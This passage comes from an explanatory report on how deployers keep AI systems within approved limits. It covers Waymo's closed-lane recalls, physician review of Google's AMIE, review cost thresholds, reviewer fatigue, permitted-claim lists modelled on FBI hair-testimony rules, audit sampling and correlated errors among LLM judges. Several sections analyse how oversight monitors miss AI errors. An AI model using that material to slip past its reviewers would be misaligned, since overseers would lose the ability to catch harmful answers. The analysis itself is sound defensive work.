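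Better handovers can prevent harm. *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program* (Starmer et al., 2014) describes a programme at nine children's hospitals that trained junior doctors to hand over patients in a fixed format at the end of a shift. The format included how ill the patient was, what remained to be done and what might go wrong, and the receiving doctor repeated the main points back. Medical errors fell by 23% and preventable harm by 30%. The study compared each hospital with its own past, so other changes may explain some of the improvement.

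For the transplant patient, a useful record would contain the question, the facts the assistant had collected, the facts it couldn't find and the reason it stopped. The pharmacist could then start with the missing kidney test instead of asking the patient everything again.

### How an automated car leaves its domain

In SAE J3016, the standard vocabulary for automated driving, a system's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which it is designed to work, which can include places, types of road, speeds, weather and times of day. A manufacturer might write "mapped motorways with a central barrier, up to 95 km/h, in daylight, without snow". Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has filed a map showing the parts of northern California where its cars may operate, including an expansion that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles approved in November 2025.

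J3016 defines the terms but leaves the monitoring to manufacturers. A car can check its position against a map, its speed against its own instruments, and the weather against sensors and forecasts. It can plan a route that avoids predictable limits, such as the edge of the map, but it has to detect others, such as sudden fog, on the road.

What should happen at the limit depends on the level of automation:

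| J3016 level | Who watches the road | Who responds at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | The driver | The driver, without waiting for a request |
| 3 | The system | The driver, after the system asks them to take over |
| 4 | The system | The system, which stops safely if nobody takes over |
| 5 | The system | The system, though it has no special limits on roads or conditions |

Level 3 is difficult because the driver may be reading when the request to take over comes. Eriksson and Stanton (2017) found in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* that drivers in a simulator took about 2 to 26 seconds to resume control when nothing urgent was happening. At 110 km/h, a car travels almost 800 metres in 26 seconds.

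A Level 4 driving system must be able to reach what J3016 calls a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip can't or shouldn't continue. The car might stop in its lane, pull onto the shoulder or drive back to its depot. The safest choice depends on the traffic and on which parts of the car still work.

### Waymo and the closed freeway lanes

In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing freeway ramps and into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven more in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane. Waymo took its cars off freeways, changed the software and began sending them back on 25 June. It reported this to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

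After the fix, Waymo recorded eight more closed-lane incidents from 1 October to 6 November and three more a few days later, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). In a separate incident, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic.

California's DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November, calling the repeated incursions an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then stopped using freeways nationwide and recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. By the end of November, it still had no permanent remedy.

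Nobody was hurt in the closed-lane incidents, and Waymo says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. A system with that safety record could still handle one condition badly. The incident counts also don't show whether the June software helped, because Waymo may have driven many more freeway miles in the autumn than in the spring.

A car can tell from a map that it is on a freeway, but the map may not show that a crew closed one lane an hour ago. A closed lane on a permitted road is like the transplant patient's question.

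Waymo's filing gives two possible causes. Some cars may have failed to recognise the construction zone, and others may have given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. A better detector would fix only the first problem. In an earlier case, described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), only the response was at fault, because an empty Waymo car detected flood water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on.

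On the day of the flood incident, Waymo narrowed its cars' approved scope of operation, using weather controls and map changes to keep them away from faster roads that were likely to flood. This is a sensible interim measure for any AI system, because a deployer can withdraw permission for a group of cases long before it knows how to handle them. The drawback is lower coverage, including the loss of many trips on roads that turn out to be dry.

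The California ban will last until Waymo shows the DMV that its corrections work, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026). This puts the burden of proof on the deployer, and the record of earlier fixes supports that choice. NHTSA is examining whether a Waymo software update failed to stop its cars from passing stopped school buses. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that most of those violations happened after the update.

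### When hundreds of cars stop at once

Stopping can be dangerous too. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. More than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at dark intersections or in traffic lanes, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. The stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation.

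Waymo said its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals in one day during a San Francisco power outage by treating them as four-way stops (Insurance Journal, *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, 2025). But the cars sometimes sent requests for remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go, and too many requests came in at once. Waymo eventually directed the fleet to pull over and park, and it later gave the cars more information about regional outages, Smart Cities Dive reports.

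Enough staff for an ordinary day can be far too few in an emergency. Suppose each of 1,500 cars asks for help once every five hours and each request takes two minutes. That makes 300 requests an hour, which ten people can handle if they work without a break. If a blackout makes every car ask every 15 minutes, the company needs 200 people. Waymo wouldn't tell the city's supervisors how many remote staff it has for each car.

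Philip Koopman, an automated-vehicle expert at Carnegie Mellon University, argued after the blackout that regulators should demand proof that robotaxis can cope with an earthquake. New California rules address part of the problem. Companies must answer emergency officials within 30 seconds, and officials can order a fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. The rules also set standards for remote staff, Sierra Daily News reports. But an order only helps if it reaches the car, and the blackout also knocked out cellular networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

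### What an assistant can copy

An assistant can't sense when it has reached its limits the way a driving system can by measuring the road edge or reading a satellite signal. Software can check a patient against the hospital's list of conditions, but it has no comparable sensor to detect that the patient has had a transplant.

Stopping safely is easier for the assistant than for a self-driving car on a freeway, which still has to be steered for the next 100 metres. A patient who asks whether to take a tablet with food is usually no worse off if the assistant declines and gives them the pharmacist's number.

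But some patients can't wait. If a patient mentions chest pain, the assistant should tell them to call an ambulance, even if its scope covers only blood-pressure tablets. A patient with one tablet left needs a same-day referral, because missing doses could also do harm. Stopping at the wrong moment can be harmful too. An AI agent that stops halfway through moving a hospital's prescriptions to a new system could leave some patients with two active prescriptions and others with none. To stop safely, it should restore the old records, or at least lock the half-finished ones and alert someone.

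The deployer therefore has to choose a safe stop for each task in advance, as a car's designers do. Using the same refusal message every time would be unsafe in some situations, just as it would be unsafe for a car to always brake in its lane.

### A doctor between the AI and the patient

Google tested a version of its medical chatbot AMIE that hands every case to a doctor (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025, *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*). AMIE interviews patients without giving them individual advice, and a second program checks each message and rewrites any that contain a diagnosis or recommendation. AMIE then writes a structured note for the doctor, with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafts a message to the patient. The doctor can read the whole conversation, edit the note and either send the message or arrange a follow-up.

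The researchers tested this arrangement on 60 fictional cases. Actors played each patient three times in text chats, once with AMIE, once with an early-career primary care doctor, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Like AMIE, the human interviewers had to withhold individual advice. Experienced doctors then reviewed the notes without knowing who had done each interview, and other doctors rated the results.

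| | AMIE | Early-career doctors | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews rated free of individual advice | 90% | 72% | 92% |
| Listed warning signs asked about | 64% | 40% | 52% |
| Leading diagnosis correct, as graded by software | 82% | 53% | 63% |
| Draft message accepted, with or without edits | 93% | 80% | 93% |
| Cases where the reviewer's edits improved the diagnosis | 7% | 20% | 17% |

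AMIE did well at the interview and the diagnosis, but the comparison probably understates the clinicians' ability. They had no training in this unusual way of working, and doctors in particular are used to giving advice during a consultation. AMIE's lapses were few and minor, such as suggesting that a patient log their blood pressure in more detail.

The last row is less reassuring about review as a safeguard. Doctors' edits improved AMIE's diagnoses in 4 of the 60 cases and made them worse in 13. AMIE's diagnoses had less room for improvement, and the raters may have wanted different things from a note than the reviewers did. Even so, the raters thought the reviewing doctor made the right decision in only half of AMIE's cases.

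Reviewers were better at catching details that AMIE had invented. They could check those against the transcript. But like the doctors who review Utah's renewals, they might not notice what the AI had failed to ask.

Reviewing an AMIE case took a doctor about 40% less time than a complete text consultation had taken in an earlier study. One doctor could therefore handle about two-thirds more patients, but a doctor would still have to read every case. Reviewers also told Vedadi and colleagues that the work took considerable effort, partly because AMIE's notes were long.

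### When a review is worth its cost

It is cheaper to send a doctor only the cases that are risky enough. Let *p* be the chance that the system's answer is wrong, *C* the cost of a wrong answer and *R* the cost of a review. If the doctor catches every error, the system should refer a case when *pC* > *R*, or when *p* > *R*/*C*. If a wrong answer costs $5,000 and a review costs $40, the threshold is 40/5,000, or 0.8%.

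Reviewers catch only a share *c* of errors, so the expected cost is *R* + (1 − *c*)*pC* with a review and *pC* without one. The review is worthwhile when *p* > *R*/(*cC*). If reviewers catch 80% of errors, the threshold rises to 40/(0.8 × 5,000), or 1%.

Reviewers can also change right answers to wrong ones, as some of AMIE's reviewers apparently did. If they do this to 0.5% of right answers, at a loss of $5,000 each, the threshold rises again, to about 1.6%.

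It seems perverse to send fewer cases to reviewers because the reviewers are bad at their job. The calculation gives this result because it offers only two choices, releasing the AI's answer or having someone check it. A third choice is to discard the AI's answer and have a pharmacist deal with the patient from the beginning. Suppose that costs $60, including the cost of the pharmacist's own mistakes, and that reviewers catch 80% of errors and spoil nothing. The cheapest choice then depends on *p*:

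| Chance that the AI is wrong | Cheapest choice | Example: expected cost of releasing / checking / starting again |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | Release the answer | At 0.5%: $25 / $45 / $60 |
| 1% to 2% | Have a reviewer check it | At 1.5%: $75 / $55 / $60 |
| Above 2% | Have a pharmacist start again | At 10%: $500 / $140 / $60 |

*p* is hard to estimate for a particular case. An average error rate from testing is no use for the transplant patient if the tests included no similar patients. Even for familiar cases, a cautious deployer would use the highest rate that the evidence can't rule out. After 250 cases without an error, the 95% upper bound is still about 1.2%, so under these assumptions the deployer should keep reviewing. The bound falls below 1% only after 299 error-free cases.

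The rule also shows that a detector can be worth using even if most of its alarms are false. The detector in the earlier base-rate example raised 590 alarms in 10,000 requests, and only 95 of those requests were actually out of domain. Reviewing all 590 would cost $23,600. At an 80% catch rate, that is worthwhile if the flagged answers contain at least six errors, which would happen if the assistant got about 6% of the 95 out-of-domain requests wrong. But at ten minutes each, the reviews would take about 98 hours, which the deployer needs to have available.

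### Tired reviewers and habitual approval

The catch rate tends to fall when reviewers see too many warnings. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006) reviewed studies of the automatic warnings that doctors see when they prescribe, and found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of the warnings. Many overrides were probably correct, since many warnings were trivial, but people who dismiss warnings all day can easily dismiss an important one.

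People searching for something also miss it more often when it is rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for a target object in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Reading medical notes is a different task, but a similar effect would mean that reviewers catch a smaller share of the AI's errors as the AI makes fewer of them.

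A confident suggestion makes the problem worse. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists breast scans with ratings that supposedly came from an AI, some of them deliberately wrong. The most experienced radiologists were right 82% of the time when the AI's rating was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%. A hospital that relies on junior staff to check its AI could therefore catch far fewer of its errors than the 80% in the example.

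Review can also become a formality because the organisation wants speed. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months after a computer flagged them, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. Those doctors were rejecting insurance claims rather than approving prescriptions, but an AI vendor that needs a doctor's signature on thousands of prescriptions would have a similar reason to rush the reviews.

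One remedy is to hide the AI's suggestion when the AI has little basis for it. *The Clinician's Veto* (LaRocco, Tan and colleagues, 2026) separates two reasons for uncertainty. The medical evidence may support several treatments, or the system may have seen too few similar patients, in which case its suggestion could mislead the doctor. In a survey of 136 American prescribers, respondents preferred a summary of competing options in the first situation and no recommendation in the second. The survey measured what clinicians want, not whether hiding suggestions prevents errors, but the mammography results are a good reason to expect that it would.

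Another remedy is to put more software between the AI and the reviewer. Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko (2026), in *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI*, propose that cheap models sort the cases, stronger models examine the doubtful ones, and people see only those that remain risky or unresolved. They argue that this would spare reviewers many false alarms, though they don't measure the effect. It could also remove real alarms, because if both models learned from similar data, the stronger one may repeat the first one's mistake and classify the transplant patient's question as ordinary.

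A deployer can measure the catch rate by slipping answers with known errors into the review queue, as airport security does with images of weapons. The planted errors should include plausible answers for unusual patients as well as obvious mistakes. If a reviewer approves one, the deployer has to remove it before it reaches a patient. If reviewers catch 30 of 50, the deployer should use a catch rate of about 60%, which raises the threshold for a worthwhile check from 0.8% to about 1.3%.

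The deployer also has to decide what happens when more cases need review than the reviewers can handle. In Utah, Doctronic's system passed 28% of renewal requests to doctors, so a surge in requests would quickly add to the doctors' workload. Releasing answers without the required review would remove the safeguard when the service is busiest. Instead, the system should stop accepting non-urgent cases, tell those patients how long they will wait or where else they can go, and keep the remaining reviewers for patients who could be harmed by waiting.

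## Checking statements against approved limits

A qualified expert can stay within their own field and still claim more than their method can show. FBI hair examiners did this in American courtrooms for decades. They were trained for the work but overstated their results, so checking their credentials wouldn't have helped. The US Department of Justice now lists the conclusions its examiners may state and has someone compare their testimony with the list. A deployer can check an AI system's answers in a similar way, and much more cheaply.

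### What a hair comparison can show

A hair examiner uses a microscope to compare more than 20 features of a hair from a crime scene with those of perhaps 50 hairs from a suspect. If the features are consistent, the hair could have come from the suspect or from someone else with similar hair. Nobody knows how many other people could be the source, because nobody has measured how common the features are. Cole, Weinstock Paredes and colleagues (2023), in *Microscopic Hair Comparison Analysis and Convicting the Innocent*, report that researchers had accepted this limit since at least the 1970s.

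In 2012 the FBI, the Justice Department and two groups that represent defendants' interests agreed to review old cases for three kinds of overstatement. Wisconsin Watch explains why each is wrong:

| Overstatement | Illustration | Why it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying one person | "This hair came from the defendant" | Different people can have hairs that look the same |
| Giving odds | "There's one chance in 5,000 that it's someone else's" | Nobody knows how many people share the features |
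| Using experience as proof | "I've compared thousands of hairs and never confused two people" | An examiner can't remember every hair, and no database of hair profiles exists |

Santae Tribble went on trial for murder in Washington, D.C., in 1980. An FBI analyst testified that hairs from the killer's stocking mask matched Tribble's in every microscopic feature, and that he had very rarely seen hairs from two different people match. The prosecutor then told the jury there was perhaps one chance in 10 million that the hair was someone else's. Tribble spent 23 years in prison. DNA tests later showed that the hairs came from three other people and a dog, according to the University of Virginia School of Law's *Bad Hair*.

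### What the FBI review found

By March 2015 the reviewers had read testimony from 268 trials in which an examiner's evidence helped incriminate the defendant. They found overstatements in 257, or 96%. Of the 28 examiners, 26 had overstated their results in testimony or in a laboratory report. At least 35 of the defendants had received death sentences, and 33 of those trials contained overstatements, according to NACDL's *FBI Testimony on Microscopic Hair Analysis Contained Errors* (2015), a joint statement by the four organisations. By 2018 the reviewers had found overstatements in 450 of 484 transcripts, or 93%.

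These percentages don't measure how often examiners linked a hair to the wrong person, because an examiner could overstate a correct result or describe a wrong one in properly cautious words. The FBI has never published the transcripts or a full account of its method, so outsiders can't check how reviewers classified borderline statements.

The examiners were more careful in written reports than in testimony. Reviewers found overstatements in only half of the 1,729 laboratory reports they read. Cole and colleagues think the most likely reason for the difference is that examiners wanted to help win the trial, though testimony is also longer than a report and the reports may come from different kinds of cases. The Ontario inquiry into Charles Smith noticed the same difference.

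The Los Angeles Times (2015) reported that until 2012, the FBI's hair examiners had no written standard for explaining their results in court. By then the FBI had taught several hundred state and local examiners some of the flawed wording its own examiners used.

### Listing what an examiner may conclude

The Justice Department approved its first list of permitted conclusions, for fingerprints, in January 2018. According to the department's *Approval of Uniform Language for Testimony and Reports* (2018), the lists set scientific boundaries for what examiners write and say. Its *Uniform Language for Testimony and Reports* page has 17 current documents, on subjects from DNA to tyre marks.

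The Department of Justice's *Uniform Language for Testimony and Reports for the Forensic Hair Discipline* (2020) allows three conclusions from a hair comparison. The examiner may include a person as a possible source, exclude them, or call the result inconclusive. An examiner who includes someone must also explain that the hair could have come from other people. The document states the main limit directly: "Forensic hair examination is not a basis for source identification."

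It prohibits all three overstatements. Examiners may not claim that a hair could only have come from one person, or give a probability without relevant data. They may mention how many comparisons they have done to describe their experience, but not as a measure of how accurate their conclusion is in the present case. They also may not call the method infallible, or claim "reasonable scientific certainty" unless a judge or the law requires that phrase.

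The document binds only the Department's own examiners. An examiner who carelessly misjudges the features can still report the wrong result in approved words.

### Who checks the testimony

The Department of Justice's *Testimony Monitoring Framework* (2024), whose current version took effect on 11 February 2025, covers the forensic laboratories of the FBI, the Drug Enforcement Administration and the firearms bureau, along with the Department's digital analysts. An evaluating official watches the testimony, live or recorded, or reads the transcript. Officials who review laboratory testimony should meet the accreditation requirements for that task, and those who review testimony on digital evidence should be experts in the subject.

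The official checks that the examiner followed the laboratory's procedures, stayed within the limits of the method and of their authorised qualifications, and used only permitted language. The official should normally finish the review within 30 days of the testimony or of receiving the record. The framework applies to expert testimony "to the maximum extent possible", which is closer to checking all testimony than to spot-checking, and it sets no sampling rate.

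The laboratory must go over the result with the examiner. Before the laboratory concludes that there was a serious departure, the official must ask the lawyer who called the examiner, and a lawyer for the agency, whether a judge's ruling or something else outside the examiner's control explains it. If the laboratory still finds a serious departure, it notifies both lawyers and follows its written procedure for dealing with it. The framework doesn't require the laboratory to notify the defendant, although prosecutors have separate duties to disclose evidence.

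Nobody appears to have published a count of overstatements before and after these rules, so their effect on testimony is unknown. The effect may be small for hair testimony. Almost three years before the first list, an FBI official said in the NACDL release that examiners had already stopped making such statements.

### What jurors hear

Careful wording protects a defendant only if jurors notice it. Springer, writing for an American research centre on forensic statistics, describes an experiment in which mock jurors heard expert testimony that broke between zero and five of the Department's language rules. The number of broken rules hardly affected how they rated the expert's credibility or the strength of the evidence. Verdicts changed only when the expert broke four or five rules. In earlier experiments, jurors convicted about equally often whether the expert described a match in strong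 or weak terms.

Real cases suggest the same thing. Cole and colleagues found that when hair evidence from state or local examiners helped to wrongly convict people in American courts, the testimony had stayed within the FBI's limits 61% of the time. Phrases such as "consistent with" apparently sounded like claims of a match. The researchers lacked complete transcripts for most of the cases in the study, so they may have missed some overstatements, but the figure is too high to dismiss.

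Teaching jurors the rules seems to work better than relying on experts to follow them. Researchers made a four-minute video explaining what an examiner may say. FIU News reports that they wanted to help jurors tell good testimony from bad without making them distrust all of it. In one of their two studies, mock jurors watched a 45-minute trial. Jurors who hadn't seen the video rated both good and bad testimony highly, while those who had seen it rated the bad testimony lower. Clarke reports in *One Solution to Jurors Giving Too Much Weight to Improper Forensic Testimony* that those who saw the video didn't become suspicious of forensic evidence in general.

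### A list of permitted claims for an AI system

Language models have also overstated results, as the hair examiners did. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original papers. A model might turn "patients in the trial improved" into "the drug helps patients", or into advice to prescribe it. The odds of such a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries of medical articles as in human experts' summaries. Asking the models to be accurate made broad conclusions more likely. Those models are now old, and the Claude models among them did much better than the rest, so the rates are a poor guide to current systems.

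A deployer can write a list for each use of its system. For the hospital's blood-pressure assistant, part of it might read:

| Subject | The assistant may say | The assistant may not say |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the tablet with food | "The approved leaflet says you can take it with or without food" | "This tablet is safe for you" |
| A new symptom | "Dizziness is a listed side effect. Your pharmacist can check whether something else is causing it" | "There's a 95% chance that the tablet is making you dizzy" |
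| Its own reliability | "The hospital has tested me on questions about this tablet" | "I learned from millions of medical records, so you can rely on this" |

Each claim in the last column has a counterpart among the hair examiners' overstatements. The list also needs an equivalent of the sentence about other possible sources. When an answer depends on a recent kidney test that the assistant hasn't seen, the assistant should say so. The jury experiments are a reason to test this caveat on patients, who may remember only being told that the tablet was fine.

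Software can then compare each answer with the list. It splits the answer into separate claims, finds the entry for each one, and checks that the patient's record contains the facts the entry requires. It holds back an answer that contains a barred claim or lacks a required warning. *Possible or Definite?* (2026) offers a way to score one part of this for clinical text, by counting how often a model keeps a doctor's "possible", turns it into a certainty, moves it only part of the way to certainty, or makes it more doubtful.

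Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, propose a more general measure of how far a system complies with any written policy, with more weight on serious obligations. It also tests whether the system still complies when someone rewords the request or puts pressure on it. They report a set of scores because a single number would hide which rules the system breaks. But automatic scores can be unreliable. *Beyond Single-Policy* (2026) tested chatbots on requests that involve several of an organisation's rules at once. It found that even strong annotators had difficulty judging the answers and that error estimates varied with the model family used as the judge.

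### What the reviewer has to see

A second language model often does the comparing, and it can't detect a departure from a document it hasn't seen. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) gives the example of a user who asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The assistant answered that its sources didn't give the cost. A reviewer that saw only this answer found nothing wrong with it three times in a row. When the researchers also showed it the sources, it found that one gave a price per square foot.

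They tested three reviewers whose prices differed at least tenfold. They scored each reviewer by averaging the share of faulty statements it caught and the share of sound ones it left alone, so guessing would give 50%. The best reviewer scored 59% without the source, while the worst scored 78% with it. Giving reviewers only the most relevant 11% of the source preserved nearly all of their ability to find errors.

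Feedback from a reviewer without the right documents can be worse than none. In one test, a model's first answers met 84% of their instructions. After the model revised them using feedback from a reviewer that couldn't see those instructions, they met 70%. When the researchers told the model to revise without feedback, the figure rose to 87%. The hospital should therefore give its reviewer the list, the patient's question and the relevant parts of the record.

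Even then, the reviewer may not follow the list. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) found that models grading answers against a supplied reference often ignored it when it conflicted with what they had learned in training. If the hospital bars a claim that appears in most textbooks, the reviewer may approve the claim because it is true. The study covered only question answering, so the hospital would have to test its own reviewer by planting some true but barred claims and counting how many it stops.

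### How much a random audit finds

People should also read a random sample of the answers. If they read each answer with a probability of 10%, the chance that they miss all of *k* bad answers is 0.9^*k*, so the chance that they find at least one is 1 − 0.9^*k*. If they recognise only 60% of the bad answers they read, the chance of finding any particular one falls from 10% to 6%, and the chance of finding at least one falls to 1 − 0.94^*k*.

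| Bad answers | Chance of finding at least one | If auditors recognise only 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 6% |
| 5 | 41% | 27% |
| 10 | 65% | 46% |
| 22 | 90% | 74% |
| 38 | 98% | 90% |

At a given sampling rate, auditors are as likely to find at least one of ten bad answers among 1,000 as among 100,000, although the larger audit requires checking 100 times as many answers. A 5% sample, the minimum that Utah's agreement with Doctronic allows in its final stage, would find at least one of the ten only 40% of the time.

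Finding one bad answer shows that a problem exists, but a 10% sample leaves, on average, nine-tenths of the bad answers unread. An audit like this is suited to recurring faults, such as an assistant repeatedly calling a tablet safe, but gives little protection against a single disastrous answer.

Auditors can do better by reading more of the answers they have reason to worry about. Suppose the hospital can read 1,000 of 10,000 answers, and 200 of the 10,000 went to patients with kidney disease. If auditors read all 200, they will see every bad answer in that group. They can then choose the other 800 at random from the remaining answers. This covers about 8% of those answers and gives a 57% chance of finding at least one of ten bad answers among them, compared with 65% if all 1,000 were chosen at random. That small loss is worth accepting if kidney patients are the most likely to get a bad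 answer, and the random sample can still reveal problems nobody expected.

### Why logs make this cheaper

The hair reviewers had great difficulty finding out what the examiners had said at trial. Many trials were 15 to 30 years old, and The Champion's *Microscopic Hair Comparison Analysis Review Project* calls obtaining transcripts a major obstacle. Almost three years after the review began, the FBI had examined about 500 of nearly 3,000 cases. When it couldn't get a transcript, it had to rely on the laboratory report, where examiners had been more careful than in their testimony.

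A deployer can store every answer the system gives. If auditors read 100 of a day's 1,000 answers and spend three minutes on each, the work takes five hours. When they find a barred claim, software can search the whole log for similar ones, and the hospital can contact the patients who received them. When a drug warning changes, the hospital can also check old answers against the updated list.

Along with each answer, the log has to include the conversation, the parts of the record the assistant consulted, the model version and the list in force that day. With only the answer, auditors could miss an error, like the reviewer that saw nothing wrong with the answer about the second floor. Because the log holds many private medical conversations, the hospital also has to restrict who can read it and decide when to delete it.

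### When the reviewer makes the same mistakes

A reviewer model with all the right documents may still misunderstand a case in the same way as the model it checks. Researchers have mostly studied this by comparing reviewers with each other. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

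If *n* reviewers' errors have an average correlation of *ρ*, a standard formula gives the number of independent reviewers who would provide about as much information: *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*). The correlation here was 0.56, so the three models were equivalent to 3/(1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4, independent reviewers. The researchers also made ten reviewers from five smaller models by prompting each in two ways. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.21, so they were equivalent to about 3.5 independent reviewers.

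Kohli (2026) got a similar result in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, which tested nine older models from seven families on whether one sentence followed from another. Together, the nine models were worth about two independent reviewers. When they were unanimous, they were right only 91% of the time. On 51 of 1,000 questions, all nine disagreed with the majority of 100 human annotators. Some of these questions divided people too, but Kohli found that difficulty explained only a small part of the shared errors.

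Using a reviewer from a different company may not prevent shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer shared more errors, but Hossain and colleagues found almost no difference between leading models from the same company and those from different ones. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found shared errors even between two different kinds of automatic judge. The leading models shared few errors with small, freely downloadable models, which were much less accurate. A vote among six leading models and five small ones was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

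For some checks, a simpler program may be a better second reviewer than a language model. Kumar and colleagues used a small model that only tests whether a statement follows from a text. When given the source text, it found 93% of the marked errors, about as many as a language model did, and raised a quarter fewer false alarms. It did little better than chance on summaries that reworded their source, so it would be better suited to checking an assistant that quotes an approved leaflet than one that paraphrases it.

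None of these studies directly measured how often a reviewer misses an assistant's errors, but if the two share misunderstandings, that rate could be much higher than the reviewer's error rate on a benchmark. Suppose an assistant gives 200 bad answers, and the reviewer misjudges 8% of answers on a standard test. If the reviewer's errors are unrelated to the assistant's, it approves 16 of the bad answers. If it shares the misunderstandings behind half of them, such as not knowing how a transplant changes the advice, it approves at least 100.

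Human auditors can tell these situations apart only if they read answers that the reviewer passed. In a random sample of 500 such answers, they would expect to find about one bad answer in the first situation and at least five in the second. Auditors should also judge each answer before they learn the reviewer's verdict, since the mammography experiment showed how easily a machine's confident verdict can sway an expert.

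## Discipline after the fact

Audits find some bad answers only after people have acted on them. Professions handle such cases through discipline. Someone complains, and a tribunal examines what the expert did and may restrict or withdraw their permission to work. Three British doctors went through this process for testifying outside their competence, and in each case a court later found the original punishment too harsh.

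### From complaint to sanction

Anyone can complain about a UK doctor to the General Medical Council (GMC). Its staff first decide whether the complaint is serious enough to pursue. If it is, they collect records, witness statements and expert reports. Case examiners can then close the case, advise or warn the doctor, agree restrictions with them, or send the case to a separate tribunal service. The tribunal decides what happened, whether it makes the doctor unfit to practise without restriction, and what to do about it. The harshest sanction is erasure from the medical register, known as striking off. Both sides can appeal to the courts.

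The General Medical Council's *Concerns about fitness to practise* (2026) gives the numbers for 2025:

| Stage | Number in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Concerns assessed | 13,465 |
| Full investigations opened | 997 |
| Cases that examiners referred to a tribunal after investigation | 184 |
| New tribunal hearings | 160 |

The rows count decisions made during the year, so they don't follow the same cases through the process. There was roughly one new hearing for every 2,600 of the about 410,000 doctors on the register. The GMC doesn't report how many cases involved doctors who spoke outside their competence. Its examples of serious concerns include sexual misconduct, violence and dishonesty, so the number is probably small.

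### Roy Meadow and the squared probability

In November 1999 an English court tried Sally Clark, a solicitor, for murdering her two baby sons. Sir Roy Meadow, an eminent paediatrician, testified for the prosecution that the chance of two cot deaths in a family like hers was 1 in 73 million. He had squared 1 in 8,543, the estimated chance of one such death.

The chance of two deaths is the chance of the first multiplied by the chance of a second *given the first*. Squaring the chance of one death is correct only if the two deaths are independent, and they may not be, because brothers share genes and a home. If one cot death raised the risk of a second to 1 in 100, the chance of both would be about 1 in 850,000.

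Even a correct figure wouldn't have been the chance that Clark was innocent, because double murder is also very rare. If it happened in 1 in 5 million families, for example, double cot death would be almost six times as common. A juror who compared only these two explanations, before hearing any other evidence, should then think innocence about 85% likely.

The jury convicted Clark, but the Court of Appeal freed her in January 2003 because the prosecution's pathologist had failed to disclose evidence. The judges indicated that Meadow's statistics would "in all probability" also have been enough to overturn the verdict, according to the Court of Appeal's judgment in *Meadow v General Medical Council* (2006). Clark's father complained to the GMC, and in July 2005 its panel struck Meadow off.

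Mr Justice Collins reversed that decision in February 2006. According to Casemine's unofficial summary, *Meadow v. General Medical Council*, he agreed that Meadow should have disclosed his lack of statistical expertise. But he thought the error was honest and common among non-statisticians, and that the panel should at most have restricted Meadow's court work. Meadow had already retired, so striking him off protected few patients.

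Collins also ruled that the GMC should never have heard the complaint. English law already protected witnesses from lawsuits over their evidence, even dishonest evidence. Collins extended that immunity to professional discipline, unless the judge who had heard the expert referred the matter. *Meadow v General Medical Council*, a summary of his ruling, quotes his reasoning that without this immunity, complaints from people upset by the evidence would have a "serious deterrent effect" on experts.

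In October 2006 the Court of Appeal rejected the new immunity, so an expert's regulator can act on what the expert says in court. But a majority agreed with Collins that Meadow had not committed serious professional misconduct. According to the case digest *General Medical Council v Professor Sir Roy Meadow, Attorney General*, the court rejected the immunity because discipline exists to protect the public from unfit practitioners, and the GMC's power to do that doesn't depend on a judge's referral.

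In *Expert immunity after GMC v Meadow*, the barristers Peacock and Foster (2006) take opposite sides on the ruling but agree that fear of complaints can drive experts away. Foster reports that paediatricians were markedly reluctant to take child-abuse cases after Meadow was punished, and would have let trial judges filter complaints. Peacock replies that such a filter can't reassure a witness, because the judge would apply it only after the witness had spoken. Peacock's objection is strong, though a filter could still have spared experts some weak complaints.

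### Richard Pool's missing experience

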